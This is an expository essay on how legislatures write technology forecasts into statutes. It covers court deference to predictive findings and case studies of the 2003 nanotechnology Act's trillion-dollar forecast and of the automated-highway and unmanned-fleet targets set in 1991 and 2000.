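# Technology forecasts in legislation, and laws that can survive a wrong forecast

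## How forecasts enter statutes and what legal weight they carry

Legislatures regularly pass laws based on predictions about when a technology will reach the market, how many people will use it, or what harm will follow if the government does nothing. American lawmakers have acted on such forecasts for nanotechnology, self-driving vehicles, the early internet, computer exports, biofuel and digital television. Between 2024 and 2026 lawmakers in the United States and the European Union did the same for artificial intelligence (AI).

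Some of these forecasts were badly wrong. How much that matters depends partly on where the forecast appeared. The enacted text is the wording that became law. In the American federal system, both houses of Congress voted for it. Committee reports, floor speeches and passages dropped from early drafts are not enacted, but people often quote predictions from them as though they were "in the law".

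### Findings and why legislatures write them

A legislative finding is a statement of fact or prediction that a legislature writes into a bill or law to explain why it acts. An operative rule commands, forbids, permits or pays for something and, unlike a finding, can be broken. In the Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act of 1992, the law at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), section 2 contains 21 findings about the cable industry, and section 4 requires cable systems to carry local television stations.

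Findings are common in American law. Shobe's *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes* (2019) found that 21 percent of 6,680 federal laws passed from 1985 to 2011 contained findings or a statement of purposes, as did 63 percent of those at least twenty pages long. Political staff write most of these passages, against the advice of Congress's professional drafters. Under the House drafting manual, drafters are to discourage findings because they belong more safely in a committee report, and to ask any member who insists on including them to supply a draft.

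Members insist on findings because they come first and are in plain language, so colleagues who won't read the whole bill may look at them before voting. Members also use them as a press release and to tell agencies what Congress expects. But a finding can be out of date on the day it becomes law. Shobe gives the example of a 2010 law against cigarette trafficking whose findings used figures from 2005, because they had first appeared in an earlier bill that failed. Congress can correct findings later, as it did in 2008 when it amended one finding in the Americans with Disabilities Act and deleted another.

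Judges also read legislative findings. Congress may legislate only under powers that the Constitution lists, and much federal law rests on the power over interstate commerce. In 1990 Congress banned guns near schools without explaining the connection to commerce, as Friedman (1996) recounts in *Legislative Findings and Judicial Signals*. An appeals court struck the ban down, stressing the lack of findings. Congress added findings while the case was on its way to the Supreme Court, which disregarded them and also struck the ban down, in *United States v. Lopez* (1995). The Court observed that Congress "normally is not required to make formal findings", but that they might have helped where the effect on commerce was hard to see. Friedman favours a firmer rule, under which courts would strike down a doubtful use of the commerce power unless Congress had made findings and gathered evidence for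 them, because findings alone can be boilerplate.

### Other places for a forecast, and how it can miss

Lawmakers can also build a prediction into the working parts of a statute, where nobody labels it as one. The main places are these:

- Findings state the prediction openly. In the Cable Act, Congress declared that without new rules the economic viability of free local television would be "seriously jeopardized".
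- A target date assumes that something can happen in time. The law at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) gave the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok 270 days to sell its American operation, and the government did not dispute that a sale in that time was commercially infeasible.
- A quota assumes a level of supply or capacity. The Cable Act makes larger cable systems set aside up to a third of their channels for local stations that ask for a place.
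- A threshold assumes that a number will go on separating the important cases from the rest. The TikTok law's general provisions reach apps with more than a million monthly users; a compute threshold in an AI law covers a model if its training used more than a stated number of arithmetic operations.
- A trigger assumes that a particular event will mark the right moment. The War-Time Prohibition Act restricted liquor sales, as the U.S. Supreme Court described it, until the end of the war and of mobilization.
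- An expiry date estimates how long a problem will last. Congress gave its rent controls for Washington, D.C., which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld in *Block v. Hirsh*, a life of two years.
- A commissioned study concedes that the legislature does not yet know. In 1972 Congress set up a permanent office to carry out such studies.

A forecast can predict a technology too early, predict it too late, or be wrong about what the technology will be or how people will use it. The usual sign of the first error is a deadline that passes before the technology arrives. The old common-law rule that a landowner's rights extended up to the heavens rested on an extreme version of the second, since judges assumed that no one could make practical use of the air.

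*A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) describes an American wiretapping law whose drafters foresaw e-mail but not how much time messages would spend stored on computers. The law protected electronic messages against interception, and its drafters had pictured messages in transit. When the Secret Service seized a bulletin-board computer, then read and deleted the e-mails stored on it, a court found no violation because stored e-mail fell outside the law's definition.

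Salvador compared 62 scholarly works published between 1930 and 2024 on obsolete laws, and concluded that a rule starts to become obsolete when a change in circumstances undermines the assumptions behind it. The rule may then become harder to enforce, stop producing its intended effect, lose its purpose or do harm. Because the sample consists of laws that scholars had already called obsolete, it cannot be used to estimate how often laws fail in this way. The study does suggest that a law's unstated assumptions deserve as much attention as its declared findings.

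Lawmakers who distrust their own forecasts can use four basic devices. A sunset clause makes a law, or part of it, expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A trigger makes a provision take effect or end when a measured event occurs. A review clause requires that the law be reassessed at set intervals, and may or may not give the reviewer power to change it. An update power lets an agency or the executive change a number or a definition without a new law.

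None of these mechanisms (sunset clauses, triggers and update powers) works by itself. The Washington rent controls had a sunset clause, but Congress kept extending them. A trigger needs someone to decide whether the event has happened. After the armistice of 1918, liquor producers argued in court that the war emergency had passed, and lost. The update power in the TikTok law only let the president extend the deadline once, by no more than 90 days, after certifying progress towards a sale. The executive suspended enforcement, and a deal for a majority-American joint venture came only after the deadline had passed.

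### Turner and the deference owed to predictions

American courts call a legislature's conclusion about what will happen a predictive judgment, and they often defer to it. The leading case arose from the Cable Act, which Congress passed over a presidential veto in October 1992. At the time, cable companies reached about 60 percent of American households and could decide which local broadcast stations those households received by cable. The Act's must-carry provisions took away part of that choice. Cable operators and programmers sued, arguing that the rules violated their First Amendment right to free speech.

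The government's defence depended on a forecast. Congress had found a "substantial likelihood" that cable operators would drop more local stations, move them to worse channels or refuse to carry them, so that the stations would lose viewers and then advertising revenue. Congress put this prediction in section 2 of the Act. The Senate committee wrote more bluntly in its report that, without legislation, the system of free local broadcasting was endangered. In constitutional cases, Shobe notes, the Supreme Court has tended to give congressional findings the same weight whether they appear in a statute or in its legislative history.

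In 1994 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the must-carry rules were content-neutral and therefore subject to intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Four justices, led by Anthony Kennedy, declined to take the forecast on trust. They wrote that the government had to demonstrate that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rules would relieve them in a direct and material way. The evidence so far did not settle either point, so the Court sent the case back. Justice Stevens would have upheld the rules at once, but he joined the order so that one outcome would have five votes.

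Eighteen months of further fact-finding produced tens of thousands of pages. In 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rules by five votes to four. It asked whether Congress had "drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence", and applied this test more leniently than it would to a government agency. There was plenty of evidence. The ten largest cable companies had served under 42 percent of subscribers in 1985 and nearly 54 percent by 1989. By the time the Act passed, cable systems had dropped 1,261 broadcast stations for at least a year, in 7,945 incidents. Stations without cable carriage had trouble borrowing money, and some had gone bankrupt.

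The majority acknowledged contrary evidence. During the years without must-carry rules, only 31 stations went off the air, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter, while 263 new ones opened. Broadcasting was still growing, though its growth rate had fallen from 4.5 percent in 1986 to 1.7 percent by 1992, and a recession might have explained part of that decline. The majority answered that Congress was entitled to choose between the explanations. Judges had to decide only whether its conclusion was reasonable on the evidence, even if it was objectively wrong.

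Kennedy gives two reasons for this deference. Congress can collect and weigh large amounts of data about an industry better than a court can, and a court that demanded more would be taking over the legislature's traditional power to make predictions when it sets national policy. He adds that Congress may act to prevent a harm before all of it has occurred. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, accepted that Congress deserved deference on complex economic questions but insisted that judges keep an "independent duty" of careful review. She asked, among other things, which of the dropped stations would still qualify for carriage under the Act and in what kind of markets the bankrupt ones had operated, but the majority thought this was too much detail to require of a legislature.

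The dissenters had a valid point, and it applies beyond cable television. Congress predicted what would happen without must-carry rules and then enacted the rules, so nobody could later observe whether the prediction was right. The seven years before the Act came closest to a test, and both sides could cite evidence from them. When a forecast describes what would happen without a law that is then enacted, review before the fact is arguably the only serious review the forecast will get.

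The U.S. Supreme Court returned to *Turner* in January 2025. TikTok's lawyers argued that China was unlikely to force the company to hand over data on its 170 million American users, because China had better ways of spying. The Court replied that it owed "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress", and quoted the remark in *Turner* (1994) that lawmakers must often forecast events without complete empirical support. It reasoned that China had spent years assembling large sets of data on Americans, so Congress could reasonably infer that China might use TikTok to collect more, even if it had not yet done so.

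The ruling relied on national security, an area where judges defer even more to the government, and the justices stressed that they were deciding a narrow question about a new technology in a hurry. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar, objected in the ABA Journal that the Court had not tested whether the threat was real. *Turner* permits that, but its lenient standard applies only to content-neutral rules. Laws that single out speech for what it communicates face strict scrutiny, as Congress found when it tried to regulate indecency on the internet.

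### When the facts change

Under *Turner*, courts ask what Congress could reasonably believe when it legislated, whereas in an older line of cases they ask what has happened since. That line starts with the Washington rent controls. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Congress passed the controls in 1919 to deal with a wartime housing shortage and later extended them to May 1922. On the day they were due to lapse, Congress declared that the emergency still existed and re-enacted them for two more years. The owner of an apartment building challenged an order cutting its rents, arguing that the emergency was over by then.

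In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that courts owe respect to a legislature's declaration about present facts, though they need not ignore an obvious mistake. So far as a declaration looks to the future, it is "no more than prophecy and is liable to be controlled by events". A law that depends on an emergency may therefore cease to operate when the emergency ends. The Court sent the case back for a finding on what conditions in Washington had been.

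*United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938) made it a general proposition that where a law rests on a particular state of facts, a challenger may show that those facts have ceased to exist. The case concerned a federal ban on interstate shipments of "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable fat in place of the cream, which Congress had found injurious to health. The Court upheld the ban and told judges to presume that economic legislation has a rational basis. The presumption made such challenges hard to win.

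In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law because it relied on outdated data. The Voting Rights Act required certain states and counties to obtain federal approval before changing their election rules, and a formula based on decades-old voting data determined which ones. Congress had renewed the formula without updating it. The majority held that the law's current burdens had to be justified by current conditions, and it struck the formula down. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that conditions had improved because the law was working, which was a poor reason for removing it. Her objection applies to any preventive law, because if the precaution succeeds, the predicted harm never appears and the original forecast looks wrong. The decision also relied on the equal standing of the states, so it does not give judges a general power to strike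 down laws based on old predictions.

In 2010 Cablevision asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Turner* itself, arguing that the facts had changed. The Justice Department opposed the request in its *Cablevision Sys. Corp. v. FCC* brief, quoting the 1992 finding about what cable operators were likely to do. The Court declined to hear the case.

These decisions offer little help to anyone bound by a law whose forecast has failed. A court will examine the facts only if the challenger has a constitutional objection, and a missed target date or an impossible quota seldom violates anyone's constitutional rights. In most cases the repair has to come from the legislature or from a mechanism it already wrote into the law.

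### Findings as a guide to meaning

Findings can also help a court decide what an unclear operative term means. Shobe argues that courts should give them much more weight than they do. Congress votes on findings and the president signs them, so the usual objection to relying on committee reports, that nobody enacted them, does not apply. He thinks judges should read all of a statute's text together and give it equal weight, without using findings to give other words a meaning those words cannot support.

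Courts have no settled practice for using enacted findings and purposes. In *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004), the Supreme Court used findings, along with committee materials, to hold that a ban on age discrimination against "any individual" protected older workers but not younger ones. In *King v. Burwell* (2015), it drew on the Affordable Care Act's findings to save tax credits that a literal reading would have eliminated in many states. But in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the majority called the term "actual damages" ambiguous and then ignored an enacted statement that agencies should be liable for "any damages". In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), the Court dismissed an enacted purpose as "not based on the text". Shobe illustrates the inconsistency with selected cases rather than a count, so its extent remains uncertain.

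Part of the explanation may be clerical. The Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which arranges new statutes into the United States Code, commonly moves findings out of the main text and into the notes, sometimes far from the rules they explain, and it omits some altogether. The findings keep the same legal force, but a lawyer has to know to look for them.

Giving findings the same weight as operative terms would have a drawback when a finding is a forecast. At present, a failed prediction in section 2 of an Act is mostly an embarrassment. If judges used it to interpret the operative terms, the error could change what the law requires.

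### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once employed its own experts to reduce errors of this kind. The U.S. Congress' *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* (1972), which opens the statute that created the Office of Technology Assessment, described the applications of technology as "large and growing in scale" and increasingly critical in their effects, both good and bad. Lawmakers therefore considered it essential to anticipate those effects as fully as possible when making policy, and they found that the agencies already serving Congress were not designed to provide timely, independent information about them.

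This forecast was modest and has proved accurate. It named no invention or date, and predicted only that technology would continue to change quickly and that legislators would need help to keep up.

Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. A law of November 19 that year gave staff who had not found other work up to 60 days' further pay and transferred the office's records and property to the Architect of the Capitol. Congress left the 1972 findings in the U.S. Code, with the transfer instructions in a note underneath. When it took up nanotechnology in 2003, it had no such office to consult.

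## Nanotechnology: the trillion-dollar forecast and the Act of 2003

Nanotechnology is the control and use of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, where materials often behave differently from the same substances in bulk. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of ten hydrogen atoms side by side. In 2000 President Bill Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative to coordinate federal nanotechnology research. The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) later gave part of that work a basis in statute.

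Supporters of the research could quote a forecast that nanotechnology would affect about $1 trillion worth of products within 10 to 15 years. A Senate bill included an altered version of the figure, but the figure never became law. That period has now passed, and whether the forecast came true depends almost entirely on what one counts.

### How the forecasters reached a trillion dollars and 2 million workers

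The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, published the figure in March 2001 in a report on the social implications of nanotechnology. *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development* (Roco, 2001) set out the reasoning a few months later. Mihail Roco was the NSF's senior adviser on nanotechnology and chaired the government subcommittee that coordinated the field, so he was forecasting the growth of a field he was also promoting.

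He started with information from industry, which suggested that nanotechnology would affect about $1 trillion of products in 10 to 15 years, between 2011 and 2016. He then assumed that each worker would produce $500,000 of goods a year, a level he called relatively large. Dividing $1 trillion by $500,000 gives 2 million workers.

Roco divided those workers among regions using the sales of one manufacturer of scanning probe microscopes, which can image and move single atoms. The company had sold about 3,000 of them in a decade, more than half the world market, and 40 to 45 percent of its business was in the United States. He concluded that the United States would need 800,000 to 900,000 trained people, Japan 500,000 to 600,000 and Europe 300,000 to 400,000.

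The $1 trillion estimate is weak because it includes the full price of any product "affected" by nanotechnology, even a car with only one part containing nanoparticles. The number of workers calculated by dividing that total therefore includes everyone needed to build the car. Most of the 2 million might never need to know anything about nanotechnology, though Roco used the number to argue for training a new generation of specialists. In his abstract, he left out the qualification "affected" and wrote that annual production exceeding $1 trillion "would require about 2 million nanotechnology workers".

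The numbers changed further as others copied them. *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*, an article on the nanotechnology news site Nanowerk, complains that the trillion-dollar figure turned up in countless articles, business plans and funding applications. It also quotes a white paper by the consultancy Cientifica that credited the NSF with predicting more than 200 million workers, a hundred times Roco's figure.

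### The findings that the Senate committee struck

Senator Ron Wyden and nine colleagues introduced S. 189, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, in the U.S. Senate on January 16, 2003. The bill opened with 16 findings. The seventh cited "various estimates", including the NSF's, that the market for nanotechnology products and services "in the United States alone could reach over $1 trillion later this century".

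The NSF's prediction was different. Roco had forecast a trillion dollars worldwide by about 2016. The drafters applied the figure to one country, a bolder claim, but extended the date to 2100, which made it almost impossible to refute. They also left out the 2 million workers.

According to other findings, nanotechnology could lead to devices the size of a sugar cube that held the entire Library of Congress, and to tiny, autonomous robotic spacecraft. It would also make possible quantum computers that could break in 30 minutes codes that would take the best supercomputer of the day 20 billion years. The third finding justified federal funding on the grounds that the benefits of long-term research were "too distant or uncertain for industry alone to support". That argument is hard to reconcile with the forecast of a trillion-dollar market in ten years, which ought to attract private investors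 without much help. Moving the trillion-dollar forecast to "later this century" removed the conflict, whether or not the drafters intended it.

On June 19 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a substitute for the whole bill. The substitute, which the Senate printed on September 15, omitted all 16 findings and began directly with the research programme. Professional drafters discourage findings anyway, so the deletion does not necessarily mean that senators had lost faith in the trillion-dollar forecast.

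The accompanying report, the Senate Commerce Committee's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), does not repeat the trillion-dollar forecast. It makes a more modest one, that for the next decade only the federal government could support the work until companies were able to use it widely in products. The committee also recorded the fears of the novelist Michael Crichton, the Prince of Wales and the computer scientist Bill Joy about "gray goo", in which self-replicating microscopic robots fill the world and wipe out humanity.

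Congress passed the bill in November 2003, and President George W. Bush signed it on December 3. The enacted text has no findings section. People who say that Congress found, or declared in law, that nanotechnology would be worth a trillion dollars are quoting, probably inaccurately, text that was deleted from a bill.

### What the Act did

The Act set up a National Nanotechnology Program to fund research, build shared laboratories and coordinate the agencies involved. It authorized spending by five of them for the fiscal years 2005 to 2008:

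| Agency | Authorized, 2005–2008 |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $1,734 million |
| Department of Energy | $1,459 million |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $307 million |
| NASA | $154 million |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $25 million |
| Total | $3,679 million |

An authorization permits spending up to a certain amount, but the money comes from separate appropriations laws that Congress passes each year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, agencies missing from the Act's list, including the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health, accounted for 46 percent of the initiative's funding in 2003, so the Act covered only about half of the effort it is said to have created.

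Congress also required an advisory panel to report at least every two years and the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences, to evaluate the programme every three years. A law enacted in 2017 changed both intervals to four years. These clauses give neither reviewer any power to change the programme.

The most surprising passage, in section 2, lists the social concerns that researchers must consider, including the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Congress asked for research, public discussion and a one-time study, without predicting that such a machine would arrive or when. The study resembled the study groups on advanced AI in later statutes. It was to examine whether the country needed standards or guidelines for the responsible development of nanotechnology, and its subjects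 included self-replicating machines and their release into nature, encryption, the enhancement of human intelligence, and AI. A second one-time study was to determine whether molecular self-assembly was a technically feasible way to manufacture things.

None of this placed a duty on private companies. The committee had expected no additional regulation of any individual or business, and the Congressional Budget Office found no mandates in the bill.

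### The feasibility study of 2006

Self-assembly happens when molecules settle into a structure without outside direction, as water does when it freezes. Some engineers proposed something more ambitious, called molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build large, complicated objects by placing molecules in exact positions. K. Eric Drexler had worked out the theory in the 1980s and early 1990s. The statute mentioned only self-assembly, and enthusiasts feared that the study would leave out molecular manufacturing. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, which promotes the field, told Nanotechnology Now that she still hoped the study would cover it, as originally planned.

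The National Research Council committee chose to go beyond its instructions. *A Matter of Size* (2006), its report, first addressed the easier question and concluded that self-assembly was certainly feasible for making materials. Manufacturers were already using it to make semi-permeable membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors.

Complex objects are harder to make because simple self-assembly has no way of correcting errors. Suppose an object needs *n* joins, each goes wrong with probability *p*, and one bad join ruins the object. The share of sound objects is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a million, 99.9 percent of objects with a thousand joins will work, but only about one in 22,000 of those with ten million joins will. Living cells and factories avoid this problem by sorting, purifying and checking parts along the way, so they do not rely on simple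 self-assembly alone.

The committee declined to give a verdict on molecular manufacturing. Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps in a laboratory, and the tools to build the machines did not exist. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket. It concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

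The council made one projection with a timeframe, and hedged it heavily. Chip makers were then etching features 90 nanometres wide. If they kept halving that width about every five years, they would reach the scale of single atoms in about 40 years, though silicon transistors would stop working before then.

The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* stressed the recommendation for experiments. A sceptic could equally stress the lack of evidence. Congress had asked whether the technology was feasible and was told that nobody yet knew, with advice on how to find out. That is a useful and inexpensive answer for a legislature tempted to act on a forecast.

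The National Research Council's discussion of responsible development concentrated on the more immediate question of whether engineered nanomaterials harm people and the environment. Some nanomaterials had harmed laboratory animals, but many of the experiments lacked proper controls, so the evidence was inconclusive. The committee called for more research and some precautions in the meantime.

### Did the forecast come true?

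By the forecasters' own estimates, their prediction was on course after a decade. They estimated that about 400,000 people worldwide worked in nanotechnology in 2008, and that the market grew from about $200 billion that year to about $250 billion in 2009. Sales were doubling every three years, and at that pace they would reach almost exactly $1 trillion in 2015. A workforce growing by 25 percent a year would reach 1.9 million by then.

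The agreement between the two figures is weak evidence, because the forecasters may have calculated the number of workers from the sales. Sales of $200 billion divided by 400,000 workers come to $500,000 each, which is the output per worker that Roco had assumed in 2001. A separate American count suggests that this assumption was too high. PCAST's *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023), by the president's council of science advisers, reports that about 3,700 companies calling themselves nanotechnology businesses had $42 billion in revenue and 171,000 employees in 2017, or about $246,000 per employee.

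Other broad estimates were higher still. The Congressional Research Service cites worldwide revenue of $731 billion from products containing nanotechnology in 2012, and a projection by the consultancy Lux Research of $4.4 trillion for 2018. With steady growth between those figures, revenue would have passed $1 trillion around the start of 2014, well within the forecast period.

Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) describes a narrower market study that projected worldwide sales of $26 billion for 2015. The trillion-dollar forecast was 38 times as large. The study counted more than $19 billion of nanomaterials, nearly $7 billion of tools and about $0.2 billion of devices, but left out the finished goods that contained them.

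| What the estimate includes | Year | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products affected by nanotechnology, worldwide | forecast for 2011–2016 | $1 trillion | Roco |
| All products containing nanotechnology, worldwide | 2012 | $731 billion | Congressional Research Service |
| Nanomaterials, tools and devices alone, worldwide | projection for 2015 | $26 billion | Nanowerk |
| Companies specializing in nanotechnology, United States | 2017 | $42 billion | PCAST |

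Michael Berger explains the gap in Nanowerk with an example from Cientifica's white paper. A $100 dose of a drug may contain ten cents' worth of nanomaterial, but the broad method counts the full $100, a thousand times the value of the ingredient. Berger compares this with ordinary colour pigments. Americans buy $2 billion to $3 billion of them a year, and nobody counts the full price of every painted, printed or dyed object as part of the pigment market.

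PCAST's count of specialist companies is also too narrow a measure, because it omits large firms for which nanotechnology is only part of the business. The broad total is a reasonable measure of how many industries the technology has reached. It is a poor guide for an investor valuing a nanomaterials company or a government planning how many specialists to train, yet the trillion-dollar figure kept appearing in business plans and funding applications.

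The definition matters even more because it covers microchips. Lux counted anything with features smaller than 100 nanometres, and decades of steady miniaturization had brought ordinary chips below that size by 2004. The National Research Council reports that Lux put worldwide nanotechnology sales at $158 billion that year, of which $146 billion came from established products such as chips, alloys and industrial minerals. Innovative nanotechnology accounted for less than $13 billion. About 1,200 start-ups had created some 6,250 new jobs worldwide, and larger companies had added another 3,000. The council said it could not verify the basis for Lux's figures.

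Much of the growth toward a trillion dollars may therefore have come from an existing industry, semiconductors, that happened to pass a numerical threshold. Cientifica projected a 2015 market of $1.5 trillion without semiconductors and $2.95 trillion with them. Chip makers would very probably have kept shrinking their circuits even without a nanotechnology initiative.

The forecast was about right or slightly low under the broad definition, but far too high under the narrow one. Roco never specified how much nanotechnology a product had to contain to count as affected, so no later measurement could establish whether the forecast was correct. In 2006 the council found that federal agencies did not report their own nanotechnology spending consistently, and it recommended a study of how to measure the economic return.

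The more dramatic forecasts missed in a different way, because they were partly about the wrong things. Senators had heard about autonomous spacecraft and swarms of self-replicating robots. In 2023, PCAST's examples of success included cheaper solar power, better batteries for electric cars, and the fatty particles that carry the active ingredient in some COVID-19 vaccines. In December 2015, the Congressional Research Service still listed the sugar-cube Library of Congress among long-term hopes.

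### An expired authorization and a law that stayed

The authorizations ran out at the end of fiscal 2008. That year the House voted 407 to 6 to renew and amend the Act, but the Senate did not act on its own version. The House passed essentially the same bill in February 2009, and it again did not become law. In 2010 a House committee put the provisions into a larger science bill, but Congress removed them before enacting it. Further attempts in 2014 and 2015 had not passed the committee stage by the end of 2015.

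Congress continued to fund the agencies through annual appropriations, which did not require it to renew the Act. Nanotechnology funding across the government rose from $1.55 billion in 2008 to $1.91 billion in 2010, then fell to about $1.49 billion in 2015. From 2020 it was steady at $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion a year.

The permanent parts of the statute stayed in force. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, as amended through December 2022, still contains the clause on AI that exceeds human capacity and authorizes spending for 2005 to 2008. When Congress lengthened the review period, it also changed "triennial" to "quadrennial" in the sections on the two special studies. Read literally, the Act now requires the National Research Council to study molecular self-assembly as part of its first quadrennial review, although the council published that study in 2006.

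In August 2023 PCAST recommended that the president work with Congress to "sunset or substantially revise" the Act. It thought nanotechnology had matured rather than failed, and had spread into other fields, so that an agency that wanted a better battery or a lighter heat shield now asked for one and let researchers decide whether to use nanotechnology. PCAST wanted to keep the subcommittee that coordinates the agencies, but suggested ending an annual budget report and the compulsory reviews, which can cost $1.5 million to $2 million each.

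PCAST was one of the Act's reviewers, because successive presidents had designated it as the advisory panel. The review clause worked in one sense, because PCAST reviewed the law after 20 years and said that much of it was no longer needed. But PCAST could only advise, and repealing any part of the law required Congress to act.

### Why the error cost so little

The forecast may have been wrong by a factor of 38, but it did little harm to the law it had helped to promote, partly because nothing in the Act depended on it. The Act did not require any company to sell a certain amount of nanotechnology by 2015, and none of its rules changed when the market reached a certain size. It authorized fixed sums for four years, and Congress could reconsider the actual spending each year based on what it had learned.

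Research spending also remains unusually useful when a forecast is wrong about timing or size. If the sponsors expected too much too soon, they are usually only disappointed. An experiment on nanoparticles produces knowledge whether the market turns out to be worth $26 billion or $1 trillion, and some of that knowledge may prove useful in a field nobody had in mind.

Still, federal agencies spent about $20.9 billion on nanotechnology from 2001 to 2015, and some critics argued that so much public money could draw companies and researchers away from better ideas. This may have happened, but nobody can observe what the same money would have produced elsewhere. The visible waste is small by comparison, because a dozen reviews since 2003 would cost no more than about $24 million at PCAST's prices.

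If Congress had written the trillion-dollar forecast into a legal obligation, for example by requiring manufacturers to buy more nanomaterials each year, companies would have had to meet targets based on a market that, on the narrow count, did not exist. Congress would also have had to define a nanotechnology product.

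## Self-driving vehicles: target dates and permissions from 1991 to 2026

Congress left dates and market sizes out of its nanotechnology law, but it wrote target dates for automated vehicles into two statutes, in 1991 and 2000. Nobody faced a penalty for missing them. Nevada and California later set conditions for putting an automated car on the road, without predicting when one would be ready. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have let manufacturers sell more unconventional vehicles each year, on the assumption that the industry would grow quickly.

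### An automated road by 1997

The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 (ISTEA) was a six-year highway law. Section 6054(b) ordered the Secretary of Transportation to develop a prototype automated highway and vehicle. Supporters hoped that computers and sensors in the cars and along the road would let traffic run faster and closer together where nobody could build more lanes.

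Congress put the forecast in the enacted text. *H.R. 2950*, the bill that became the act, said the programme was meant to produce either a working road for fully automated driving or "an automated test track" by 1997. The second option made the target easier to meet, because a test track is far easier to build than a public road. The system also had to work with equipment fitted to both new and existing cars.

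The same part of the act authorized $659 million over six years for "intelligent vehicle-highway systems", a term that also covered traffic control and information for travellers. Congress asked for a report within two years on nontechnical obstacles, including privacy, antitrust law and legal liability.

The Department of Transportation devoted about a tenth of its research budget in this field to full automation, according to the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998). The department interpreted the 1997 goal as requiring a public demonstration. A consortium of nine organizations began work in October 1994. Its members included General Motors, Lockheed Martin, Carnegie Mellon University and California's transportation department. The consortium had three years to stage the demonstration and seven to choose a preferred design for an automated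 highway system.

The consortium met the first deadline. In August 1997 it ran automated vehicles on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 north of San Diego, and more than 500 officials, executives and other guests attended the opening, according to The Auto Channel's *NAHSC* (1997). Some vehicles found their lane with cameras, while others followed magnets in the road. The Federal Highway Administration's *Demo '97 A Glimpse Into the Future* presents the event as proof of technical feasibility and shows the agency's project coordinator driving with his hands off the wheel.

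In 1997, carpool lanes served as an automated road for a few days, which met the goal on a generous reading. Nobody had built an automated road for public use or was close to doing so.

The department had begun to doubt the plan in late 1996. It asked for an outside review in June 1997, two months before the demonstration, according to Menzies's *Review of National Automated Highway System Research Program*. In December it announced plans to stop funding the consortium and spend the money on nearer-term devices such as collision warnings. ISTEA had just expired, which left the department short of research funds and hastened the decision.

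The Transportation Research Board reviewers agreed with it. They thought seven years was too short to choose a single national design, and criticized the department for asking the same consortium both to promote automated highways and to judge whether they made sense. Most of the opposition the consortium met was about money, politics, the environment and liability rather than whether a car could steer itself. Its early results favoured separate lanes for automated cars, and state officials doubted they could pay for these or defend them politically. Environmentalists worried that extra road capacity would bring more traffic and pollution. Manufacturers and insurers wanted to know who would be liable after a crash.

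These were close to the obstacles Congress had listed in 1991. The deadline made them harder to deal with because staging the demonstration took effort away from studying them. The reviewers noted that the consortium had designed the event to display the technology rather than assess it.

The goal was also partly a forecast of the wrong technology. Congress had asked for an automated highway and vehicles designed for it, but the driverless taxis that eventually arrived carry their own sensors and share ordinary city streets with other traffic. The reviewers had pointed out that new road technology is usually added gradually to the existing system, and they disagreed about whether full automation would ever follow.

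### One-third of the fleet by 2010 and 2015

Congress set more precise targets in October 2000. Section 220 of *Public Law 106–398*, the defense authorization act for fiscal 2001, made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" that one-third of operational deep-strike aircraft would be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of operational ground combat vehicles by 2015. Deep-strike aircraft attack targets far inside enemy territory.

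Later writers often described these goals as stronger or broader than they were. *UAVs (Follow Up)*, a 2007 post on Military.com, says Congress "mandated" the aircraft target. FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, described the vehicle target as 30 percent of all Army vehicles. A National Academies study went further, saying Congress had mandated that at least one in three future Army systems be unmanned.

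The enacted law defined both fleets narrowly. The deep-strike fleet consisted of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft that the Air Force planned to have in 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to penetrate working air defences. Thirty unmanned aircraft would have made up a third of a fleet with 60 crewed aircraft. The ground target covered only vehicles bought through the Future Combat System, an Army programme to equip its future force. "Unmanned" included vehicles that a person drove by remote control, so Congress was forecasting vehicles with no one on board, whether or not machines made the decisions.

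The act reserved $100 million for demonstration programmes. It also required the Secretary of Defense to report by January 31, 2001, after Congress had chosen the target dates, on how each service would proceed and what this would cost through 2030.

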